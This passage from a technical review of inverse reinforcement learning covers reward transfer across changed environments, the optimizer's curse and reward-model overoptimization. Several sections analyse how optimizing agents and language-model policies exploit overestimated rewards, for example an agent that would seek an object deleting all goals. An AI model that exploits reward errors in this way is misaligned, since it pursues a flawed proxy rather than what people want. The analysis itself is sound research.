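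AIRL also needed adjustments before its rewards could train a new policy. Late in training, the discriminator only has to distinguish the demonstrator from the current policy, so the reward can lose the signal that guided earlier policies. Fu and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping samples from the previous 20 rounds in the discriminator's training data. On the robot tasks, they also restricted the reward to a linear function of the state variables. This restriction helps if the true reward is mostly forward speed, but it might not suit a more complicated goal.

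### Scores when nothing changes

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods in four unchanged environments, with 50 demonstrations for each.

| Task | GAIL policy | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

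GAIL and the action-dependent version of AIRL each did best on two of the four tasks, so learning a reward gave no clear advantage. The state-only version of AIRL did worse than the action-dependent version on all four. An engineer using AIRL therefore has to choose between the action-dependent version, which copies behavior better, and the state-only version, which transfers to new environments.

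This loss in performance is smaller with the maximum-likelihood method of Zeng and colleagues, which alternates small improvements to the policy with small improvements to the reward. Its state-only version scored 2.5 to 7.1 percent below its action-dependent version on five unchanged robot tasks, with five demonstrations per task.

Unlike behavioral cloning, GAIL practices in the source environment while it learns, which makes a large difference when demonstrations are scarce. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of method on four simulated robots. The paper's own method, also called f-IRL, adjusts a reward that depends only on the state until the policy visits each state as often as the demonstrator does. With a single recorded run, one version of f-IRL reached 82 to 94 percent of the demonstrator's score, while cloning scored about zero on every robot. With 16 runs,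 cloning reached only 2 to 47 percent.

Most of this advantage seems to come from practice. A third method in the same test, which practiced in the environment but learned no reusable reward, reached 49 to 94 percent with one recorded run. The theoretical results that favor cloning assume many more recordings. Imitation with practice may be enough for someone who has few recordings and a simulator of the unchanged environment.

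### Later results on the disabled ant

Other researchers have tested newer methods on the disabled ant. The next table gives the number of recorded runs and the scores of policies retrained on a learned state-only reward and on the true reward.

| Reported by | Method | Recorded runs | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL | not stated | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL | 16 or 32 | 141.1 | 315.5 |
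| Ni and colleagues | Maximum entropy IRL | 16 or 32 | 145.5 | 315.5 |
| Zeng and colleagues | f-IRL | 1 | 156.45 | 320.15 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Maximum likelihood | 1 | 187.69 | 320.15 |

The best learned reward gives about 59 percent of the score from the true reward, up from 41 percent for AIRL in 2018, but the differences between neighboring rows are too small to rank the methods with much confidence. Zeng and colleagues got a higher score from f-IRL with one recorded run than its inventors did with at least 16. In the inventors' own test, the older maximum entropy method did slightly better than f-IRL.

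Ni and colleagues also report 232.5 for f-IRL, but this is the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it can't be compared with the averages in the table. They copied the GAIL and AIRL scores from the 2018 paper instead of measuring them again. For GAIL they list −29.9, which is its score in the maze, instead of −58.8, its score on the disabled ant. Zeng and colleagues list 130.3 for AIRL, the same as the 2018 figure, so the three papers do not provide three separate measurements of AIRL.

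A newer benchmark disables different pairs of legs in the source and target environments. Wizwand's leaderboard *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,3 disabled (Target)* lists scores from January 2025. In the target, TraIRL reached 2,918, or 87 percent of the demonstrator's 3,369, and f-IRL reached 1,598, or 47 percent. The two were much closer in the source environment, at 82 and 74 percent, according to Wizwand's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Ant Leg 1,2 disabled (Source)*. Source scores therefore poorly predicted performance after the change. I2L, an imitation method, came second in the target with 77 percent, ahead of two methods that infer a reward. The leaderboard gives only averages, not how much scores varied between runs.

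### Trouble reproducing AIRL

Ni and colleagues ran AIRL on the disabled ant but could not match the 2018 score. In unchanged environments, even after extensive tuning, AIRL reached only 19 percent of the demonstrator's score on one robot and at most 1 percent on the other three. When they used the reward learned on the first robot to train a new policy from scratch, the policy scored −3 percent, although the dynamics had not changed. Zeng and colleagues had similar difficulty and left AIRL out of their comparison in unchanged environments.

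Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a modified version of AIRL on both of the original transfer tasks. The method learned to imitate the intact ant well from 50 demonstrations. Arnob then retrained the policy on the learned state-only reward. Retraining solved the changed maze, with results that varied widely across ten runs, but failed on the disabled ant.

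Arnob suggests that the original ant's leg proportions may have made relearning easier in 2018. Another possible cause is the search for a new policy, since retraining began from the policy for the intact ant, and Arnob notes that such a policy explores little. In the maze, starting runs from more varied positions improved the results. The experiment does not show whether the reward or the search was at fault. To find out, one could use the learned reward to score a policy that crawls well. If it scored higher than the failed policy, the search would be at fault.

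Scores on the disabled ant are safest to compare within a single paper. Training on the true reward gave an average of 1,089 in Arnob's tests, more than three times the 315.5 reported in 2018. If the two scores are on the same scale, AIRL's 130.3 is 12 percent of what is achievable. But Zeng and colleagues used the same type of training algorithm as Arnob and got 320.15, so the tests may have differed in some other way, such as the length of a run.

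### Does the training algorithm explain the failures?

Fu and colleagues trained their policies with trust region policy optimization, which learns only from fresh experience. In their failed attempts, Ni and colleagues and Arnob both replaced it with soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Two papers from 2024 argue that this change harmed the learned reward.

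Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the entropy bonus. They derive the following formula for the reward $r'$ that AIRL learns with soft actor-critic, when the true reward $r$ depends only on the state:

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]-h(s)+\beta\sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi^*(a' \mid s')].$$

The terms with $h$ are ordinary potential shaping. The last term depends on the demonstrator's policy $\pi^*$, and therefore on the source dynamics, so it could distort a policy trained in another environment.

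This term appears because the derivation assumes that the learner gets an entropy bonus and the demonstrator does not. If both get the same bonus, the term appears in both Bellman equations and cancels. It also vanishes if the demonstrator always takes a single best action, since $\log 1=0$. The formula therefore describes a problem only for demonstrators who vary their choices for reasons other than the bonus. The problem is an error in the behavioral model (the assumed link between a demonstrator's reward and choices), not a general defect of soft actor-critic.

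*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) gives a different explanation. An algorithm that reuses old experience can correct for changes in its policy by weighting each old action by the ratio of its current probability to its earlier one. When the policy has changed a lot, these ratios vary widely and make training noisy. The argument is sound for algorithms that use such ratios, but standard soft actor-critic does not use them.

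Both papers recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh experience, then training the new policy in the target environment with soft actor-critic. They tested this on three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long, and report that it significantly improves transfer. Both explanations predict this result, so it does not help us choose between them. It does offer a plausible reason why AIRL worked in 2018 but failed for later researchers.

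### A condition that does not guarantee transfer

The same two papers propose a new condition for when a state-only reward transfers. Let $P$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrator's policy, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. Zhang and colleagues call it necessary and sufficient when the discount factor is close to one.

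A small example shows that it is not sufficient. Suppose there are two states, and the next state is equally likely to be either one, whatever the demonstrator does. Then

$$P-I=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, as required. But actions have no effect here, so the records reveal nothing about a state-only reward. Random transitions leave the same gap in Fu and colleagues' theorem.

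The condition fails because $P$ averages over the demonstrator's actions, while evidence about a state-only reward comes from differences between actions. A potential $h$ can hide in a state-only reward only if

$$\sum_{s'}\big(p(s' \mid s,a)-p(s' \mid s,a')\big)h(s')=0\quad\text{for all } s,a,a'.$$

If only constant potentials satisfy these equations, the records determine the reward up to a constant. An analyst who knows the transition law can check this by stacking all the differences $p(\cdot \mid s,a)-p(\cdot \mid s,a')$ as rows of a matrix and confirming that its rank is $|S|-1$. In the two-state example, every difference is zero, so the rank is 0 instead of the required 1, and the records do not determine the reward up to a constant. Under deterministic dynamics, the test is equivalent to Fu and colleagues' requirement that a chain of links connects all the states.

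Zhang and colleagues also argue that their condition almost always holds in large environments. They prove this for random transition matrices in which every state can lead directly to every other state, and extend the proof to cases with a few obstacles. In a maze or a robot, though, each state leads directly only to nearby states. Even when the condition holds, a reward learned by AIRL may not transfer.

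### Using the old demonstrations in the new environment

An engineer who still has the demonstrations and can practice in the target environment can learn a reward there instead of moving a finished one. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the disabled ant, running each method directly in the target environment with one recorded run from the intact ant. The method looks for a reward that makes the disabled ant behave as much like the recording as it can.

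| Method | Reward learned in the source | Reward learned in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, state only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |

For the two best methods, learning the reward in the target environment gave scores 18 to 21 percent higher than transferring a reward learned in the source environment. These methods can use the old recordings because a state-only reward depends on the ant reaching similar states and doesn't require the same leg movements. The agent copies where the demonstrator went and works out for itself how to get there.

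Matching the demonstrator's states only works if those states are still useful and reachable. A disabled ant can still move forward, even if it can't match the original speed. In the changed maze, the demonstrator's path leads to the wrong side of the wall, so visiting the same places could keep the agent away from the goal. A reward that captured only the value of the goal would not have this problem.

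IQ-Learn, which estimates action values first and then derives a reward from them, failed under both arrangements. Zeng and colleagues attribute the failure to inaccurate value estimates that depend heavily on the source dynamics, as the action values at the junction did.

### Demonstrators that match the assumptions

In all of these robot tests, the demonstrator is another trained policy. Fu and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and hid that reward from the learning algorithm. Ni and colleagues trained their demonstrators with soft actor-critic, selected the best runs as demonstrations, and used the same algorithm and settings to train the learner on most tasks. The previous section's tests of choosing environments and of estimating source and target together also used simulated demonstrators.

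This is because researchers need to know the true reward to score a policy in the target environment, and they know it only if they wrote it. But it means that the demonstrator does maximize a reward, nearly always succeeds, and chooses in much the way the method assumes. The goals, such as reaching a place or running forward, also suit a state-only reward.

The robot tests are therefore useful for checking whether an algorithm recovers a transferable reward when its main assumptions are roughly true, and several methods failed them. But a good score does not show that the same method would recover a person's reward, because people have habits, misunderstand their surroundings and care about how they do things as well as where they end up. Even with demonstrators that roughly fit the assumptions, the best learned rewards gave less than two-thirds of the benchmark score on the disabled ant,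 which is another reason for caution.

### What human data add

Nobody knows a human demonstrator's true reward, so researchers usually measure how well a model predicts people's choices. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues did this for choices about risk in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022). Their data give people's certainty equivalents for lotteries. A certainty equivalent is the sure payment a person considers as good as a given lottery. They compared standard economic models, which have a few parameters for preferences, with flexible machine-learning predictors that assume no theory of choice.

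The flexible predictors did better when the training and test data came from the same domain, such as one group of subjects facing one set of lotteries, but the economic models were more reliable at predicting choices in a new domain. This is direct evidence from real people that a model with more structure can predict worse in familiar conditions and better in new ones. Comparing models only in the source environment can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong one.

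The study does not test a change in dynamics, because each lottery is a separate choice with stated odds and does not affect later options. The economic models' advantage comes from extending a pattern of preferences to new people and new gambles. It is less clear whether preferences inferred from a long sequence of decisions would transfer as well, because potential shaping can hide errors that a one-time choice would expose.

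The Google Maps project inferred a reward from sequences of human decisions. Its 16 to 24 percent improvement is the increase in how often the recommended routes matched the routes people took. Each destination poses a new routing problem, so the reward had to work for many goals, but the researchers tested it on the same road network that supplied the trips. Matching past routes is good evidence that the reward captures what drivers prefer on existing roads, but weak evidence about what they would prefer after a bridge opens or a highway closes. The recorded trips may not show whether drivers like a particular road itself or what it makes possible.

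At Waymo, a self-driving car company, adding a reward clearly improved on copying. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a driving policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving by combining imitation with reinforcement learning. In the most difficult test scenarios, this policy had over 38 percent fewer failures than imitation alone. Imitation alone already performed well in easier scenarios, which the recordings covered well.

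But Waymo's researchers wrote this reward themselves instead of inferring it from the drivers. It is a simple reward that penalizes collisions and leaving the road. Their result supports adding a reward when the recordings contain few dangerous situations and engineers can state what must not happen. It provides no evidence that an inferred reward would have helped, or that the policy would transfer to a car that handles differently. A direct test would need data on people's behavior before and after a real change, which economists have had for a school subsidy.

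## Optimizing a learned reward beyond the demonstrations

The comparison between structural econometrics and reward learning first fails when the estimated reward contains errors. An economist who uses that reward to predict people's behavior gets a wrong forecast, whereas using it to control an agent can send the agent to the states whose reward is most overestimated.

### The same error in a forecast and in an agent

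Suppose the city adds a third road at the junction, to a new place C. No traveler has been there. The true reward for arriving at C is 0, but the estimate is 1.25. With the same discount factor and noise scale as before, the model gives the new road a value of 1.125, against 0.9 for Left. The softmax rule then predicts that 67 percent of travelers will take the new road, but only 4.5 percent do.

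The travelers follow their own preferences, so the economist's error doesn't change where they go. The city may build a road that few people use because of the error, but traffic counts will soon reveal the mistake. An agent trained on the same reward does go to C, 67 percent of the time under the softmax rule and every time if it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. It gains nothing there, but its score under the estimated reward is higher than the demonstrators', so the training log shows no problem.

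### One hundred unvisited states

An error of 1.25 becomes likely when the search covers many states. Suppose that 100 states no demonstrator visited are each truly worth 0, and that their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 100 estimates average close to 0, but the highest is about 1.25 on average, because the largest of 100 normal draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If there is also a real goal worth 1, and the analyst knows its value exactly, the chance that at least one worthless state appears better is $1-0.977^{100}$, or about 90 percent.

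Picking the highest of these unbiased estimates introduces bias, because a state is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased.

| Unvisited states | Average highest estimate | Chance that one beats the real goal |
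|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | over 99.9% |

The highest estimate grows slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of states, so making the estimates more precise helps more than reducing the number of states. If the standard deviation of the estimates falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance that at least one of 100 states has a higher estimate than the goal drops from 90 percent to 0.3 percent.

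When there are few options, the winner's estimate is less inflated if one option is clearly better than the rest. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected figures for a choice among three options, the winner falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average if the options are equally good, but by only 0.21 if their true values are two standard deviations apart. The real goal in the example above is also two standard deviations better than its rivals, but it usually loses because there are 100 of them.

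The calculation leaves out the evidence from states that the demonstrator could easily have reached but never did. The reward in such a state is probably not very high. An IRL method that solves the whole decision problem for each candidate reward takes this into account, because a high reward there would imply visits that never happened. But the demonstrations provide no such evidence about states that the demonstrator could not reach, and a change in dynamics can bring those states within reach, as the new road did with C.

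### Discounting uncertain estimates

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate toward what the analyst expected before seeing the data. Suppose the analyst expected the true rewards of unvisited states to vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as that of the errors. On average, half of each estimate is then error, so the adjustment shrinks the estimate of 1.25 to about 0.63, and the real goal ranks highest.

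This adjustment changes the decision only because the analyst knows the goal's value much better than the other values. If all the estimates were equally uncertain and the analyst had expected the same of each option, the estimates would shrink by the same proportion and keep their order. The adjustment would then correct the forecast of how well the chosen option will do, but would not change the choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) studies how to correct the inflated estimates of winning options in randomized experiments. It likewise finds that the best correction depends on the decision maker's objective, for example valuing the selected winner accurately or minimizing regret.

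A pessimistic agent is even more cautious. It might rank each state by its estimate minus two standard deviations. The highest-scoring unvisited state then scores about 0.25, and the chance that any of the 100 unvisited states beats the goal is 0.3 percent. But if the target environment contains a new state that is truly worth 1.5, its score averages 0.5 after the deduction, and the agent passes it up 84 percent of the time.

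Two methods build pessimism into IRL from a fixed set of recordings. *CLARE* (2023) calls the problem "reward extrapolation error" and makes the learned reward conservative outside the data, which encourages the policy to stay in states that the data support. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) reports that existing methods often overestimate the rewards of unseen actions, and it infers the reward from value estimates that penalize such overestimates. Pessimism suits a hospital that has records but can't experiment. It is less useful in a changed environment, where familiar behavior may no longer work, as when the ant with two disabled legs had to crawl in a way that no demonstrator had.

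### Low error on the data, high regret in use

Engineers often judge a learned reward by its average error on held-out data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret for a policy trained on the reward. They also proved that, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions still allow such a policy to have high regret.

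A short calculation shows how both results can be true. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the true reward $r$, and $\hat\pi$ the best under the learned reward $\hat r$. With $J$ again standing for expected total reward, now discounted,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{s,a}\big[d^{\pi^*}(s,a)+d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big]\,\big|\hat r(s,a)-r(s,a)\big|.$$

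This holds because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the learned reward, and switching between the learned and true rewards changes each policy's score by at most the learned reward's errors on the states and actions that policy visits.

A test on held-back data weights each error by how often that state and action appear together in the data. If every state-action pair makes up at least a share $m$ of the data and the average error is $\epsilon$, no single error can exceed $\epsilon/m$. Regret is then at most $2\epsilon/((1-\beta)m)$, so a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. But suppose the rarest pair makes up one ten-thousandth of the data and $\beta=0.9$. To guarantee regret below 0.1, this bound requires an average error below 0.0000005. An overestimate of 1.25 for that rare pair adds only 0.000125 to the average error, which an ordinary test would not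 detect.

The bound also shows why coverage matters. Recordings of a good demonstrator cover the states that $\pi^*$ visits in the source environment, so errors there tend to be small. They may not cover the states that $\hat\pi$ visits, because the optimizer chooses those after the reward has been fitted. Once the dynamics change, even $\pi^*$ may visit states that the demonstrator never visited.

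### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

A common safeguard is to penalize the new policy for departing from a reference policy, such as a clone of the demonstrator or a language model before reinforcement learning. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's choices. Fluri and colleagues proved that, even with penalties of this general type, a learned reward with low error can still lead to a policy with high regret.

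Suppose a reference language model gives a certain bad answer once in a thousand attempts. The answer's true reward is 0, but its learned reward $\hat r$ is 2. Every other answer has a true and learned reward of 1, so the average error on the reference model's answers is only 0.002. With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(\hat r/\lambda)$ and rescales. It gives the bad answer 0.7 percent of the time with $\lambda=0.5$, 13 percent with $\lambda=0.2$, and 96 percent with $\lambda=0.1$. A strong enough penalty prevents this failure, but we can't tell from the learned reward how strong it must be.

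Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on what any method can achieve with an imperfect reward. They measure coverage by $C$, the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over answers $y$ drawn from the target policy $\pi^*$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. If the target policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives once in a thousand attempts, $C$ is 1,000. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers. For every method, there is some problem in which it falls short of the target policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $C=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this minimum shortfall is about 0.08.

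A KL penalty can fail to come within a constant factor of this limit, whatever its weight. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, $\tfrac12(C^\pi-1)$, where $C^\pi$ is the same coverage measure for the new policy, does come that close. It penalizes a shift toward rare answers much more heavily. A policy that always gives the one-in-a-thousand answer has a KL divergence of $\log 1000\approx6.9$ but a chi-squared divergence of about 500. In the example, a chi-squared penalty with a weight of 0.1 limits the bad answer's probability to 1.1 percent, and cutting the weight to 0.01 raises this only to about 10 percent.

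However, neither penalty can distinguish an overestimated answer from a rare answer that really is good. If the one-in-a-thousand answer were truly worth 2, the chi-squared policy would still give it only 1.1 percent of the time.

The same thing happens at the junction with swapped exits, even if the analyst has recovered the true reward. The clone goes Left 95.3 percent of the time, although the correct choice is now Right. With a KL penalty of weight 1 for departing from the clone, the agent goes Right only 11 percent of the time. With a weight of 0.3, the clone's preference for Left exactly offsets the reward advantage of Right, so the agent goes Right half the time. Lowering the weight to 0.1 raises this to 99.8 percent. Staying near the demonstrator is safest when the correct behavior has hardly changed, but then a clone would also do well.

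### Rewards that track the wrong feature

More data would shrink the random errors in the 100-state example. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a different kind of error. They trained neural networks to predict the true reward in recordings of a skilled policy, which is easier than inferring a reward from demonstrations alone. In one task, an agent on a small grid earns 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. The agent covers the block when it arrives, so the network learned the shortcut of predicting a reward of about 1 when no goal block was visible and about 0 when one was.

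The researchers confirmed this by editing the images. When they removed the goal, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they put goals in two corners and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. With many goals, the output was negative.

In an environment with two goals, policies trained on the faulty reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The network's output was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 everywhere else, so reaching a goal still scored best. Michaud and colleagues also describe a change that would be disastrous, though they did not test it. If the grid contained an object that deletes every goal, an agent trained on this reward would head straight for that object.

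The network used a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where it relied mostly on the score display. In Breakout, the display changes one step after the reward, and the network tracked the ball instead. Hiding the display left the learned reward for Breakout unchanged but made the one for Seaquest much noisier.

Pessimism requires an estimate of where the reward is uncertain, and shortcuts can make that estimate wrong. A common approach, described in the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. But models trained on the same recordings may all learn the same shortcut. They would then agree on the wrong reward, and a pessimistic agent would have no reason for caution. Wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses can also produce errors that every model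 shares.

### When further optimization starts to hurt

A policy can improve for a while under a faulty reward before it gets worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures how often this happens. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The researchers generated grids, trees and random decision problems and gave each a true reward. They then made a series of faulty rewards by blending the true one with another random reward. As they optimized the faulty rewards harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. This figure counts drops of any size and depends on how they made the faulty rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often inferred rewards fail.

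Their explanation is geometric, and a cleaning robot can illustrate it. The robot starts idle and can divide an hour between vacuuming and dusting. An hour of vacuuming is worth 1 and an hour of dusting is worth 0.8, but the learned reward for dusting is 1.2. An optimizer that climbs the learned reward by the steepest route increases the time spent on both, with dusting time growing slightly faster, until the hour is full. The robot then vacuums for about 27 minutes and dusts for 33, for a true value of 0.89. After that, the optimizer can raise the learned reward only by replacing vacuuming with dusting, which it does until the robot only dusts and the true value falls to 0.80.

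One can describe each policy by its values of $d^\pi(s,a)$. The set of all possible policies is then a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in which the optimizer moves. If the learned and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, a step along the learned reward inside the shape improves both. When the optimizer reaches a side, it has to move along that side, which can lower the true reward. In the robot example, the two rewards are only 11.5 degrees apart.

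Karwowski and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. If the analyst knows that the angle between the rewards is at most $\theta$, optimization should stop when the gain in learned reward per unit of distance moved falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the learned reward vector. For the robot, this threshold is 0.31. The gain is 1.56 before the hour is full and 0.14 afterward, so under this rule the robot stops when the hour is full, which is the best point on its path.

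The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to protect against every true reward within the angle $\theta$, including many that would have kept rising. If dusting were actually worth 1.3, for example, the robot should dust for the whole hour, and stopping early would lose about 10 percent.

The angle also depends on the transition law, which is a more serious problem for transfer. It is zero when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, as the true reward and the $\sigma\log\pi$ reward do at the original junction. After the exits are swapped, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so the angle is 180 degrees. An analyst who estimated $\theta$ in the source environment would see no reason to stop optimizing the learned reward.

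### Overoptimized reward models in language models

The best measurements of this rise and fall come from language models, whose developers fit reward models to human comparisons of answers. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large reward model and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimized against these smaller models with reinforcement learning or with best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

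The gold reward first rose and then fell as optimization continued. With $D=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ as the distance from the original model, the gain in gold reward under best-of-$n$ followed

$$R(D)=D(a-bD),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The peak is at $D=a/(2b)$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. More comparisons and larger reward models gave higher gold rewards. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at a given distance, although they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

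Random noise that is equally large for every answer can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that with independent normal noise, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the learned reward, but more slowly. A fall requires other kinds of error, such as larger errors for unusual answers or a feature that stops being a good guide at extreme values. In the 100-state example, the real goal ranked below an alternative because of the first kind of error, since its value was known exactly and the alternatives' values were not.

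Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not prevent overoptimization. In experiments where GPT-4 judged the answers, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimization can appear before such training completes one pass through the data.

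Huang and colleagues explain the pattern for best-of-$n$ with a two-part bound. One part shrinks in proportion to $C/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, because a larger batch is more likely to include a good answer. The other grows as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ because a larger batch is also more likely to include a badly overestimated answer. On a set of school math problems, best-of-$n$ accuracy rose and then declined as $n$ increased, while their method with the chi-squared penalty kept its accuracy.

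How far to optimize also depends on how much data went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma_r\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $\sigma_r$ is the spread of true rewards among answers, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of $M$. Optimization beyond that point cannot raise the limit and may do harm.

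They tested how the best gain depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gain, against 80.3 percent for the square root of $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. If the gain were strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to using noisy comparisons to pick the best of many draws from a normal distribution. In the 100-state example, at the opposite extreme, the true values are all equal, so the optimizer selects only noise.

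These experiments used a model as the judge and kept the task the same. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a new policy. An inferred reward used in an environment with new dynamics is under the same optimization pressure, but the data behind it are less relevant.

### When economists optimize too

Economists sometimes use estimated preferences to choose an action, and at least one such project went well. Rigoglioso (2011) describes how Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra redesigned the pay of a contact lens manufacturer's sales force. The company had paid bonuses for meeting quotas, a faulty reward that the salespeople were optimizing. Those who had already met their quota had a reason to delay further sales until the next period, and those with no hope of meeting it had a reason to delay their effort.

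Nair and Misra modeled each salesperson's behavior, simulated sales under other pay plans, and found that removing quotas would raise profits. They worked out a new plan with the company's managers, who introduced it at the start of 2009. Revenue rose by 9 percent, or about 1 million dollars a month. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed to the rise, though the recession would have pushed sales down.

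The project risked the optimizer's curse, which is picking a plan only because the model overestimated its benefits. Nair and Misra limited this risk by considering changes that economic theory already favored instead of searching for the best of all possible plans. If five plans are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent, the best-looking one is overestimated by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 4.9 for a million plans. The managers could also reject a plan that made no sense to them, and the company could drop the new plan if sales fell. Chung, Kim and Park (2020) similarly compared another sales force model's predictions with what happened under a new policy, and report that the model was accurate.

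The most important protection was probably that the company already knew its own goal. It used the estimated preferences only to predict how salespeople would respond, and it measured success in revenue, so it could tell from its accounts if the model was wrong. An agent trained on an inferred reward often has no such independent measure, and its score goes up when it exploits an error in that reward.

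Engineers can borrow some of these protections by comparing a handful of candidate policies, asking people to review them, and trying the best one on a small scale before relying on it. But a short list of familiar policies is unlikely to include the unexpected solutions that make a reward more useful than a clone. Economists would lose much of their protection if they had a computer search millions of tax schedules for the one with the highest predicted welfare. Unlike revenue, welfare is calculated from the estimated preferences, so the search would favor schedules whose benefits the model overestimates.

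## Wrong assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses

Every method of inferring a reward needs a behavioral model, the assumed link from a demonstrator's reward to their choices. If the model is wrong, a false belief or a bad habit enters the estimate as a preference. Economists face this problem too, but its consequences differ, which is the second way the comparison with econometrics fails. The error often does little harm when an economist forecasts the behavior of the same people, because they keep making the same mistake. An agent that optimizes the estimated reward pursues the mistake as a goal, and collecting more recordings does not correct the estimate.

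### A traveler with the wrong map

In the original junction, Left leads to G, which is worth 1, and Right leads to B, which is worth 0. Suppose a traveler wants to reach G but believes the exits are swapped. With the usual discount factor of 0.9 and noise scale of 0.3, this traveler turns Right 95.3 percent of the time and usually ends up at B.

An analyst who doesn't know about the false belief assumes that the traveler knows the roads and cares only about the destination. In the earlier notation, $x$ is the taste for turning left and $y$ is how much better G is than B. The records give $x+0.9y=-0.9$, and the state-only assumption sets $x=0$, so $y=-1$. The analyst concludes that B is better than G by 1. This reward fits the records perfectly, so a test on held-out trips would not expose the error.

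The next table shows how often three policies reach G.

| Policy | Original layout | Exits swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of the traveler | 4.7% | 95.3% |
| Agent trained on the inferred reward | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The clone keeps turning Right, which happens to be correct after the swap. The agent has an accurate map and uses it to find B in either layout. Better planning makes the agent do worse, because without the softmax noise it would never go to G when it could go to B.

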